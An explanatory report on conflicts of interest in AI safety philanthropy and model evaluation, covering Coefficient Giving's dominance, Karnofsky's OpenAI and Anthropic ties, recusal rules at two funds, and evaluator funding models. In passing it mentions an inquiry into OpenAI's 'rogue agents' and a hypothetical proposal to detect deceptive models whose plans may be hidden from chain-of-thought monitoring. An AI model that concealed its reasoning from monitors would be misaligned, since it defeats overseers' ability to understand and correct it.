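The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eleven funders, and its figures for 2025 add up to about $554 million. Coefficient accounts for $400 million of that, or 72%. If Coefficient's own figure of $351 million is used instead, its share is about 70%, though that figure may leave out some policy work.

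Many of the digest's numbers are best guesses from public information. It counts some money twice, because some of the listed funders give to each other. It leaves out Coefficient's non-public grants, which would raise Coefficient's share. It also leaves out government grants, donors who aren't on the list, and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, all of which would lower Coefficient's share. For that share to be only 40%, the other funders would have to have given $600 million, almost four times the digest's figure for them. Roughly 70% is therefore a reasonable estimate of Coefficient's share of known philanthropic funding in 2025, but not of all spending on AI safety.

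The digest forecasts that Coefficient's share will fall to about 56% in 2026, even though its giving will more than double. It forecasts $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. These forecasts are rough. The Longview figure is just its total for the first half of the year, doubled.

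Some of the other funders also have ties to Coefficient. Coefficient Giving (2025) says in the announcement of its new name that it gave Longview early operating support. Lightcone Commons, a new fund on the digest's list, gets part of its initial money from Moskovitz.

### From a grant to an invitation

The best-documented route into these networks is MATS, a fellowship that trains people for careers in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, describes its growth. In 2019, Coefficient gave $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and admits 4–7% of applicants. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. According to Berger, alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some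 of the biggest AI companies and government institutes.

A MATS fellow can meet a mentor who recommends her for a job in which she may read records that the public never sees. MATS chooses the fellows, but Coefficient helped decide that the programme would exist and grow.

Shared offices and invitation-only meetings can work in much the same way. Hosts choose whom to admit, but the funder decides which hosts can afford to operate. Hosts who want another grant have a reason to invite people the funder respects, even if the funder never asks them to.

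Grant applications also give the funder information. Applicants describe their unpublished results and plans, so a grantmaker who reads many proposals learns what groups across the field are working on before those groups know about each other. Coefficient made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, according to the digest, and will also have turned down many proposals. Grantmakers can use this knowledge to introduce people working on the same problem. They could also pass one applicant's idea to another, though there is no evidence that Coefficient has done this.

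A favourable decision can then bring in other donors. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* says that Coefficient and Longview had both evaluated and endorsed the research organisation and were recommending it to donors in their networks. Coefficient also lists possible grants for donors who want to choose for themselves. If five donors give because they trust the same evaluation, only one person has examined the organisation's work.

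According to the digest, Coefficient usually finds its grants through its own research, so applying isn't the usual way to get one. Coefficient also starts organisations that it thinks should exist. In 2026 it approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him found an institute. Quick decisions are easier when the applicant is famous, like Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, or when the grantmaker can ask a friend about them, which puts unknown researchers with no friends in the field at a disadvantage.

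This could put outsiders at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that Coefficient has excluded anyone. There is no documented case of it telling a fellowship, an office or a meeting organiser to refuse somebody. Admission rates can't show whether people have been excluded for their opinions. If 1,000 people apply for 50 places, the admission rate is 5% even if the selector rejects ten strong candidates because of their opinions and admits ten others instead. To detect this, somebody would need to read the rejected applications.

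### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The funder itself gained admission to an AI company in 2017. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what OpenAI would do with the money.

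According to the page's section on relationships, OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

This frank disclosure named the people, described how close they were, and appeared on the same page as the case for the grant. But Open Philanthropy said much less about how it had managed these ties. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best fitted its plans, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not say whether they stayed out of that judgement, or whether Karnofsky stayed out of the decision to give the money. It did consult other safety organisations and AI laboratories, which gave it some protection against relying too much on friends.

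OpenAI's staff also reviewed the page before publication. They could catch errors about their organisation, but they could also comment on how the funder explained a grant that benefited OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy counted its existing informal relationships with OpenAI's staff as an advantage because they would help the two organisations communicate. It was probably right, since people who trust each other share bad news sooner, and a funder that wanted to influence OpenAI's approach to safety had good reason to start with people it knew. But that trust also makes it harder for the funder's staff to judge the company their friends work for.

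The page also called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us". Open Philanthropy had at first disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, but by 2017 it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. This agreement was part of the case for a $30 million grant. Funders naturally prefer organisations that share their goals, but a researcher who rejected Open Philanthropy's view of AI risk would have lacked that advantage.

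Open Philanthropy also offered to improve connections between OpenAI and groups concerned about AI risk, including the Future of Humanity Institute, another of its grantees. The page doesn't list any introductions it later made.

It is hard to say what the board seat achieved. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* pointed out that one can rarely show what a board would have done without a particular director.

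### Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic

The 2017 disclosure was soon out of date. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic. She became its president, and by then she and Karnofsky, who were a couple, had a stake in two competing companies.

| Date | Change of role | What he said or did about the conflict |
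| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Left OpenAI's board | Cited a potential conflict over Anthropic |
| 2021 | Shared the post of chief executive of Open Philanthropy with Berger | – |
| 8 March 2023 | Took leave to work on AI safety standards | Disclosed his wife's shares two weeks later |
| 27 July 2023 | Berger became sole chief executive | – |
| April 2024 | Left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank | Wanted less ambiguity about his role in funding |
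| January 2025 | Joined Anthropic | – |

Karnofsky's conflict of interest was probably most severe between 2021 and March 2023, when he shared control of Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of research on whether AI companies are dangerous. His wife was the president of one such company, Anthropic. In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky explains that Berger led most of the work on causes with verifiable results, while he himself increasingly focused on the very long-run future, a category in which Open Philanthropy included risks from advanced AI. A grant to a critic of Anthropic might have reduced the value of his wife's shares, and a grant to train safety researchers might have given Anthropic more people to hire.

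Karnofsky (2023), in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, wrote that his wife had made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares. She had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. He said he often opened meetings by mentioning this conflict of interest, and that his work on safety standards might be limited to advising, with no formal powers.

The pledge reduces how much the couple would personally gain if Anthropic did well. It doesn't remove their interest in its success, because people who plan to give their money away usually want to have more to give.

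When Karnofsky left for Carnegie, he wrote that Open Philanthropy would benefit from "less ambiguity about my role in its funding decisions". This suggests outsiders could not easily tell how much influence he still had, nine months after Berger became sole chief executive. Adam Scholl, a commenter, replied that the conflict was more alarming in a job that might influence national policy. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development.

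Two weeks later, Karnofsky (2024) answered in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares. He said that the decision was hers and that the shares carried important voting rights. He also said his new job gave him no authority over grants. He had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he thought nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the shares. He didn't expect this to reassure everyone.

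His argument is somewhat persuasive, since somebody who wanted only to protect his wife's shares would not call for a pause. But a conflict of interest can also affect which safety measures a person chooses to work on. At Carnegie he wrote about voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. Such commitments probably cost Anthropic less than a pause would. But he may well have chosen them because they were achievable and a pause was not, and a person with no shares could have made the same choice.

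Karnofsky left entire jobs, but outsiders can't tell from those moves which individual grants he stayed out of while he held them. They would need to know this to judge how well Open Philanthropy managed the conflict. Anthropic did not announce that it had hired him. He updated his LinkedIn profile, and Mathews and Goldman reported the change in February 2025. He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the same subject as before, but readers now know who employs him.

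### One funder's view of who can be trusted

Critics can reasonably worry that a funder this large unintentionally decides who counts as a trusted insider. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, two of the three investigators had recent ties to the same funder. Ajeya Cotra had left Open Philanthropy only the year before, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient had awarded Redwood $36.6 million the previous November.

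Coefficient may have hired Cotra and funded Redwood because they were good at this work, and METR may have chosen them for the same reason. But a skilled investigator without Coefficient's support would have had less chance to build the reputation that gets someone called in at a day's notice.

The first reply to the critics is that few others would have funded the field. Coefficient argues that competition leads AI companies to spend too little on safety, because they receive the rewards of progress while other people bear much of the risk. Berger told Semafor, of the companies, that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". When Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, very few philanthropists were interested. Without its money, the field might have been much smaller, and not necessarily more diverse.

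Coefficient's grantees also criticise companies. Redwood's staff worked on both of the summer's critical reports about OpenAI, and a funder that wanted to protect the whole industry would be unlikely to fund such work. But OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so the reports are weak evidence about whether personal ties to Anthropic make Coefficient's grantees gentler on Anthropic. Severe criticism of Anthropic by an organisation that depends on Coefficient's grants would be better evidence. Berger rejects the suggestion of favouritism: "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

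People who object to Coefficient's beliefs may not be satisfied by either kind of criticism. Answering them would require knowing how Coefficient treats good applicants who think its fears about AI are exaggerated.

Other donors have entered the field, as the digest shows, but some have stronger financial conflicts than Moskovitz and Tuna. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board (Inside Philanthropy, 2026). TNW cites an estimate that the foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Much of this is stock in the companies that safety researchers examine, so a research group could reduce its own donors' wealth by publishing something that lowered the share price. A fall in AI shares would also cut the budget for outside scrutiny, perhaps just when companies were under pressure to save money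 on safety. The Facebook fortune isn't entirely separate from the industry either, because Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops AI.

People at the start of their careers have fewer alternatives. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the Long-Term Future Fund is closing after making more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. Many people and organisations received their first grant from it. Its successor started with about $1 million and was trying to raise more.

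### METR's donors

METR does not name Coefficient in the list of donors on its website. Dependence on Coefficient's money would be most worrying at METR, because no other evaluator has comparable access to Anthropic. METR names the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as the source of its first large institutional funding. Its other listed donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

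METR's share of the Audacious Project funding was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its roughly $71 million in commitments from 2026 is more than four times as much. An organisation that can raise this much from so many sources could probably survive displeasing any one of them.

The donor list doesn't rule out a connection to Coefficient. It gives no amounts, so one donor may have provided most of the $71 million, and it ends with thanks to "many others". It also includes pooled funds run by Longview, which Coefficient helped in its early years. Still, the available evidence is against the claim that METR depends on Coefficient.

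METR isn't typical, though. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. They also recommended $68 million for Epoch AI over three years, more than double what they gave it over the previous four. Epoch received $22.7 million in October, almost exactly a third of the $68 million, so that was probably the first year's instalment. Epoch has other donors and sells some services, but it would have to shrink considerably if Coefficient stopped funding it.

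Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it often hesitated to supply too high a proportion of an organisation's funding. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget but less comfortable with its share of other AI grantees' budgets. Coefficient now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more funding. Larger grants allow them to do more work and pay competitive salaries, but also make them more dependent on Coefficient unless other donors increase their giving at the same rate.

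### Influence without a grant

METR's case also shows that influence doesn't always come with money. Cotra spent years working on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, and Berger's letter describes METR and Forethought as excellent homes for the kind of research she and other departing staff had done. Even if METR never took money from Coefficient, the two organisations would probably still agree that people could lose control of advanced AI and that this deserves urgent study. They might both be right, and shared beliefs can come from reading the same evidence, but people who share beliefs may also be slow to notice the same mistakes.

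Recusal helps much more with some of these ties than with others. Suppose a researcher asks for money to test whether reports of AI misbehaviour are overstated. The grantmaker assigned to the proposal is married to an executive at an AI company, so she passes it to a colleague who owns no shares and knows nobody in the industry. But he has believed for ten years that AI may cause a catastrophe, which is partly why the funder hired him, and he thinks the project is a waste of money. The recusal has removed the family tie but not the belief, and if everyone who held that belief also stood aside, nobody would be left to decide.

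Recusal rules, like those some grant committees have adopted, also don't cover future interests. Berger writes that some people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at AI companies. A grantmaker who may want such a job has a reason not to offend the company, but she can't reasonably recuse herself from every grant that concerns a possible employer.

A second opinion from somebody who disagrees with the funder's strategy would help more with shared beliefs. It would take time, though, and Coefficient has been moving towards faster decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and if so, slow decisions could do a lot of harm. It could keep the quick process for most grants but ask a sceptic to review the largest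 ones, where a few weeks' delay would do little harm compared with a mistake. It could also ask a sceptic to read a random sample of its rejections each year.

Berger warns against part of the problem, a "strategic funder" trap in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. But he also wants his staff to take more responsibility for whole problems and to found the organisations they think are missing, and he admits that this conflicts with avoiding the trap.

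Recusal remains useful for ordinary personal ties such as Berger's. He disclosed in a footnote to the letter that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025, but he did not say whether he recuses himself from Coefficient's decisions about MATS.

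## Recusal rules at the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Outsiders can learn more about how recusal works at two funders of AI safety research smaller than Coefficient Giving. At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a small committee of part-time managers votes on grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) instead asks several reviewers, called recommenders, how each would spend money from its main donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

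### What grant reviewers control

Applicants have limited control over who reads the unpublished results and plans in their proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tells applicants for its 2026 round that its advisers, affiliates and any evaluators it enlists may see their applications, and that it may share them with other funders. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers have copied almost all their open applications, where applicants agreed, to Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders coordinate their grants. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who evaluates applications there and has worked on four SFF rounds, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the only restriction on taking part is being trusted to keep information confidential.

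Reviewers also influence what everyone else can learn. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the LTFF's successor will leave a grant out of its public database if it and the grantee agree that the work should not be publicised. Some work needs this protection, but the reviewer who judges the danger may be pursuing a different approach to the same problem. That reviewer could sincerely overestimate the risk of a rival's project, and the applicant would probably never find out why the fund rejected it.

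### The Long-Term Future Fund's rules

The LTFF's managers expected to give much of its money to people they already knew. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, therefore proposed a policy under which the fund would disclose many relationships but rarely bar a manager from voting. He published the draft for public comment in *Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020).

The draft supplemented a rule in another draft policy at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. That rule covered a manager's "own organization", which meant any organisation that had employed her in the past 12 months, that she reasonably expected to join, that employed her partner or a close relative, or in which she had a board seat or a substantial financial interest. She could not propose, argue for or vote for a grant to such an organisation, but she could give neutral information or argue against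 the grant.

EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, later moved towards more recusal and less disclosure. In *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, Kaufman (2023) found that the EA Funds website cited a conflict policy without linking to it, and located a beta version in a January 2022 forum comment. The beta seems to be the latest version outsiders can read.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | 2020 draft | 2022 policy |
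| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner (current or within the past year) or close family | No vote | No discussion or vote by default |
| Housemate | May vote, but the fund publishes the tie if it makes the grant | No discussion or vote by default |
| Close friend or close collaborator | Must disclose, may vote | No discussion or vote by default |
| Ordinary friend | No duty | Depends on the risk of bias |
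| Rival or long-standing opponent | Manager decides whether to disclose | Depends on the risk of bias |

Under the 2022 policy, a manager tells the fund's chair that she has a conflict but needn't say what kind. She also removes her access to the evaluation document so that her colleagues can speak freely. She may still give information or an opinion, as an outside referee would.

If only a manager with a conflict of interest can judge a proposal, the fund tries to pass it to another good grantmaker. If that fails, EA Funds would rather have the conflicted manager evaluate the proposal than nobody, once the chair and the executive director have discussed the case. In EA Funds' example, the fund might still make a grant for a technical AI safety proposal from a housemate of the only manager who understands the topic.

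Under the 2020 draft, donors would have learned about the housemate. The 2022 policy doesn't require the fund to publish conflicts or recusals, so donors can't check how often it makes exceptions. The head of EA Funds later said that it often suggested carrying on as usual or joining the discussion without voting, both of which are laxer than the written default.

### Privacy and the best-informed judge

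Some commenters thought the 2020 draft was too lax, and one wanted close friendship or active collaboration to bar a vote. Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project to assess it, and that they were also the most likely to have a conflict. The whole committee could spend an hour at most on each grant, too little time for an expert to share what she knew. If she recused herself, her colleagues would either drop the grant or base their votes only on trust in her assessment. Recusal would also punish applicants for getting to know grantmakers.

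Jonas Vollmer argued that a recused manager could still supply information, and that her absence would make the others investigate more carefully. He later ran EA Funds, and the 2022 policy largely follows his view. In Habryka's experience, people who recuse themselves stop arguing for a grant, even if the rules let them continue. Neither gave figures for how many good grants recusal had prevented, so it is hard to say who was right. Habryka's point is strongest for unusual projects, where only one person may know the case for a grant.

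The draft also asked managers to publicly disclose past romances with applicants if they voted and the grant went ahead. It suggested counting any relationship that had lasted more than two weeks or three dates. Commenters on *Request for Feedback* warned that this could discourage people from applying, or pressure them to reveal their private lives to get a grant. A manager could keep the relationship private by recusing herself, since the fund did not generally publish recusals, but the fund would then lose her vote. Habryka defended the explicit wording, writing that more than half of the clearest abuses of power he had seen from conflicts of interest involved romantic relationships, and that vaguer policies had done almost nothing about them.

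One commenter described a compromise from the Australian Public Service. Staff report any real or apparent conflict to a senior manager, who decides how to handle it and keeps a record that isn't public but is available if somebody complains. The 2022 policy includes the private report but doesn't mention a record. Without one, the fund would struggle to answer a complaint years later.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides the decision

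Each SFF recommender states how much value the next dollar would add to each project, instead of voting on whether to make a grant. A recommender might rate a project's first $100,000 highly and its next $100,000 much lower. An algorithm then cycles through the recommenders, each time directing money to the project where that recommender values the next dollar most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender, and in 2025 he could also adjust the final amounts.

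At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one enthusiastic recommender can get a project funded, and a hostile one can't veto it but may persuade the others in discussion. Recusal is therefore less disruptive than on a voting committee. In at least one earlier round, recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and the group voted on how to treat them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but could not join the discussion or fund the organisation. Others could still fund it if they valued it enough. However, an undeclared friendship is more dangerous than on a voting committee, because the recommender can get a friend's project funded without anyone else's agreement.

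The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), among the six recommenders on the Main Track. The fund recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, but only $46,000 of it came from the Main Track. The other $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track, a separate panel of three that included Mowshowitz. This split is what one would expect if Bourgon and Soares had stayed out of the decision, though it doesn't show what they told their colleagues.

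It can be hard to define a recommender's own organisation. In the same list, the Eisenstat Research Program was recommended for $593,000, including $251,000 from the Main Track, and MIRI was the receiving charity for half of the grant. The money was for the programme, not for MIRI's general work, so a sensible rule might or might not treat it as a grant to MIRI. Outsiders also can't check every recommender's ties, because three of the twelve chose to remain anonymous.

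Tallinn has a conflict of interest that recommenders' recusals cannot remove, because he led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and some SFF applicants examine or criticise AI companies. SFF's account of how it set the 2025 amounts mentions no exception for these applicants. Tallinn or an SFF adviser also chooses the "speculators", who approve early grants. Over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one of these grants. That figure leaves out most of the applications that speculators turned down, so it is not an approval rate.

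SFF's funding recommendations are somewhat reassuring. They include $548,000 for METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which tracks companies' safety practices. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI, which would presumably hurt Anthropic's shares. But a list of successful applicants can't show whether anyone else lost funding for criticising Anthropic. Tallinn is free to spend his own fortune as he likes, so he can't sensibly recuse himself, but SFF could publish each amount before and after his adjustments.

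The LTFF's remaining money is now moving to a similar system. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's managers will distribute about $2.8 million, mainly through Lightcone Commons, which Habryka founded and which uses SFF's algorithm. Lightcone waived its usual 5% in fees on this money (up to $140,000) to avoid any perception of a conflict. A commenter welcomed the waiver but pointed out that many recipients will still be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

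*Lightcone Commons* explains that evaluators receive 2% of any other money funders direct through them. An evaluator earns the same percentage whichever project she backs, so the fee gives her no reason to favour a particular applicant. But funders choose which evaluators to follow, so she has a reason to recommend projects they already like.

### When too few reviewers remain

Strict recusal can leave a voting committee with too few members to decide, and a commenter noted that the 2020 draft had no procedure for this. Take an illustrative committee of five that needs a quorum of three members without a conflict. Each member has a 40% chance of a conflict with any given applicant, independently of the others. The committee falls short if three or more members have a conflict:

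- Exactly three: 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² = 0.230, because there are ten ways to choose three people from five.
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 = 0.077.
- All five: 0.4⁵ = 0.010.

These add up to 0.317, so the committee can't decide about 32% of its cases. It could lower the quorum or bring in outside reviewers:

| Arrangement | Chance of too few reviewers |
| --- | --- |
| Five members, quorum of three | 32% |
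| Five members, quorum of two | 9% |
| Two outsiders added, each with a 40% chance of a conflict, quorum of three | 10% |
| Two outsiders added, each with a 10% chance of a conflict, quorum of three | 3% |

Adding outsiders from the same small field helps about as much as lowering the quorum, and adding outsiders with few ties to the field helps much more. When both outsiders are available, which happens 81% of the time, the committee fails only if all five regular members have a conflict. But outsiders with few ties may know less about the work, and each one is another person who reads unpublished proposals. A quorum of two requires no extra people, but it leaves the decision to a pair who may simply agree with each other.

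Real conflicts are correlated, because a well-connected applicant knows several members and a newcomer may know none. Suppose half the applicants are insiders and half are newcomers, and each member has a 70% chance of a conflict with an insider and a 10% chance with a newcomer. The average is still 40%, but the original committee falls short for 84% of insiders and under 1% of newcomers, or 42% overall.

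A quorum also requires a minimum number of voters, but no particular expertise. If only one of the five members understands a topic, the committee loses its expert to recusal in 40% of cases, even when the other four can all vote.

### Reviewers with rival research agendas

The 2020 draft mentions rivalry, such as working on a project that competes with the applicant's for donations, only among the factors that managers could weigh for themselves. The rule on a manager's own organisation even lets the manager argue against a grant. These rules were evidently meant to guard more against generous reviewers than hostile ones. *COI policies for grantmakers*, a 2023 guide, does list people who run a competing project and people the reviewer has often argued with online. It suggests that a grantmaker with a conflict could share information and opinions but not vote.

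This works reasonably well when two organisations want the same donation, but competing ideas about how to do the research are harder to handle. In a hypothetical case, an applicant wants $200,000 to detect deceptive models by reading their chains of thought. The only panel member who understands the subject has spent eight years on another method, which examines the model's internal calculations. She objects that models will learn to keep their plans out of their chains of thought.

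She can't get rid of this conflict as she could sell shares in a competing company, because her doubts come from the same eight years of work that make her worth asking. The fund wants her opinion on which research will succeed, and in Thompson's terms that opinion serves the primary interest. Her reputation and her next grant are secondary interests that favour the same answer, so even she may not know how much they affect her. The fund could replace her, but anyone else who knows enough to judge the proposal probably has a preferred method too.

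A mixed panel helps most when each member can fund something alone, because on a committee that decides by majority, four members who share an approach can outvote the fifth every time. In SFF's 2025 round, the Main Track recommended nothing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, while the Fairness Track recommended $318,000. Main Track recommenders may have liked the group but expected others to pay, so the lack of a recommendation doesn't prove they opposed it. Either way, the group did not need their approval. Whoever picks the panel still decides which approaches it includes.

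Written dissent would suit a voting committee better. The reviewer in the invented case could write her objections without voting, and separate the claims others can check ("40 conversations are too few") from those they can't ("this approach is a dead end"). The applicant could answer the checkable claims. After a few years, the fund could see how often her predictions about rival projects had come true. But in a small field, applicants may guess who wrote the objections, which could make reviewers less frank. Her colleagues may still defer to her, since she is the only one who understands the proposal.

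In that situation the applicant could appeal to a reviewer who uses chains of thought in her own work. She could tell the panel whether the objection is as strong as the panel had assumed, but she might be too kind to the proposal, so she shouldn't decide the appeal alone. An appeal takes time and shows unpublished work to another possible competitor, so the applicant should be able to refuse a particular reviewer. The LTFF's grants have averaged about $42,000, and few grants of that size would justify an appeal. A fund could reserve appeals for much larger grants, and for applicants whose proposals the same reviewer has opposed before.

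## Disclosure, recusal and funding rules compared

The recusal rules at the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund apply to grantmakers. Third-party evaluators need similar rules for their staff's shares and friendships, and they also have to decide whose funding to accept. So far, they have written most of their rules themselves.

### Rules that evaluators have adopted

The nearest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations published in 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party evaluators. According to Kalkar and colleagues, under AEF-1 people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own equity in it. This rule is easy to apply because a person either owns shares or doesn't, but it doesn't cover someone who hopes to work at the company or whose best friend works there.

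Evaluators adopt AEF-1 voluntarily, and outsiders have trouble checking whether they follow it. Adan and colleagues assessed several evaluation projects against it, but had to judge independence from outward signs because the contracts were not public.

METR refuses money from AI companies and from employees of the leading ones. According to its *Why donate?*, it also refuses donations made "at the direction of" such an employee, who could otherwise ask a foundation to give on her behalf. METR promises to reduce other conflicts where possible, though it decides for itself what is possible, and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies.

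Money made from AI companies can still reach METR in other ways. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations, and that fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic. The rule on donations doesn't apply to him because he is an investor, not an employee. METR has enough donors that this probably makes little difference. METR also earns a small part of its income from the European AI Office, which it advises on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. The Office supervises the companies METR assesses, so it has an interest in METR's findings.

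METR accepts free model access from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its rules allow this but would forbid a cash payment of the same value. Free access can't pay salaries, but METR would find it hard to work without it, as in the Hugging Face investigation.

Apollo Research charges for its evaluations and tries to limit the influence that comes with the fee. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it doesn't accept other grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. Without this second rule, a developer could pay an ordinary fee for an evaluation and later reward a flattering one with a research grant. Apollo also recuses from an evaluation any staff member "who is considered to have a financial interest" in the company. This could cover more than direct shareholdings, but Apollo decides who has such an interest. Its published norms don't mention family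 or former colleagues, and they don't require Apollo to tell readers when it has recused someone.

SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, charges some companies the cost of an assessment and charges others nothing. In every public report, it discloses whether the company paid and any other relevant conflicts. Developers can identify confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to hide poor results, and SecureBio states whether any redactions affect its conclusions. To decide what is too dangerous to publish, SecureBio uses a reference set called BioTIER or consults academics, civil society and governments, so a developer can't remove a passage just by calling it dangerous.

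These principles bind SecureBio but not the companies it works with. Under Anthropic's terms for embedded evaluators, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of part of the August risk report. That seems to conflict with SecureBio's principle that it controls what it writes, but the principles cover assessments of models, and SecureBio may regard reviewing a company's report as different work. Either way, readers need to know the contract terms as well as the evaluator's policy.

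### Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

An evaluator paid by the company it assesses has a reason to keep that company happy. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie think many AI evaluators are small enough for a single client to have similar influence over them.

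Evaluators still have a good case for charging. Apollo argues that they deserve fair pay, and wants the field to resemble larger, established industries. If evaluators work for free, donors pay for a service to some of the world's most valuable companies, and the amount of evaluation depends on the donors' generosity. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the job.

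METR addresses funding conflicts by relying on many donors. It says independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising and helps keep its findings accurate. But donors also have their own interests and beliefs, as Coefficient Giving's role in the field shows.

Choosing the evaluator may matter more than paying it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. If the banks had paid the same fees but had no say in which agency did the rating, an agency would have gained little by being lenient. By the same reasoning, refusing company money solves only part of METR's problem, because the companies still decide whether to invite it.

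Under pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund, which picks and pays the evaluators so that no company chooses or directly pays its own. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and the developers' Frontier Model Forum would provide the first money. The fund would replace an evaluator that had worked with one company for a set period.

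This plan depends on the companies' goodwill. A developer that disliked an assessment could stop contributing, and if two or three of the largest did so, the fund would lose most of its income. The fund's managers would know this when they chose an evaluator.

Kalkar and colleagues would require payment by law. Under their proposal, an official body decides which evaluators are qualified, and those evaluators bid for an assessment by submitting a plan. A committee rejects the technically inadequate plans, then compares the costs of the rest. Its members serve fixed terms and follow disclosure and recusal rules. The company can object to the chosen evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The fund pays as the work reaches agreed milestones, with no extra payment for a favourable result or a longer list of failures. The people who run the fund don't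 see the findings, because the findings might affect whom they hire next.

| Funding | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator still depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid contract | The company | The company | The next contract |
| Donations | Donors | The company, by granting access | The next invitation, and the donors |
| Voluntary pool | Companies, perhaps with some donors | The fund | Companies' willingness to keep paying |
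| Compulsory pool | Companies, by law | The fund's committee | The committee |

Parts of this arrangement already work elsewhere. American companies have to pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors. Britain's financial regulator can order an outside review of a firm and choose the reviewer, at the firm's expense. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts, shows the risk of voluntary funding. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to add more money.

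A compulsory pool would make its committee a powerful new gatekeeper, because the committee would decide which evaluators get most of the work. Its members would need to understand a field in which, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, evaluators and company staff often know each other and think alike. Many of the bodies in their proposal don't exist yet. One of the authors also has a stake in the proposal, because they run an evaluation company that might apply for the money. Even so, a compulsory pool is the only one of these arrangements in which a company can neither pick its evaluator nor punish it by refusing to pay.

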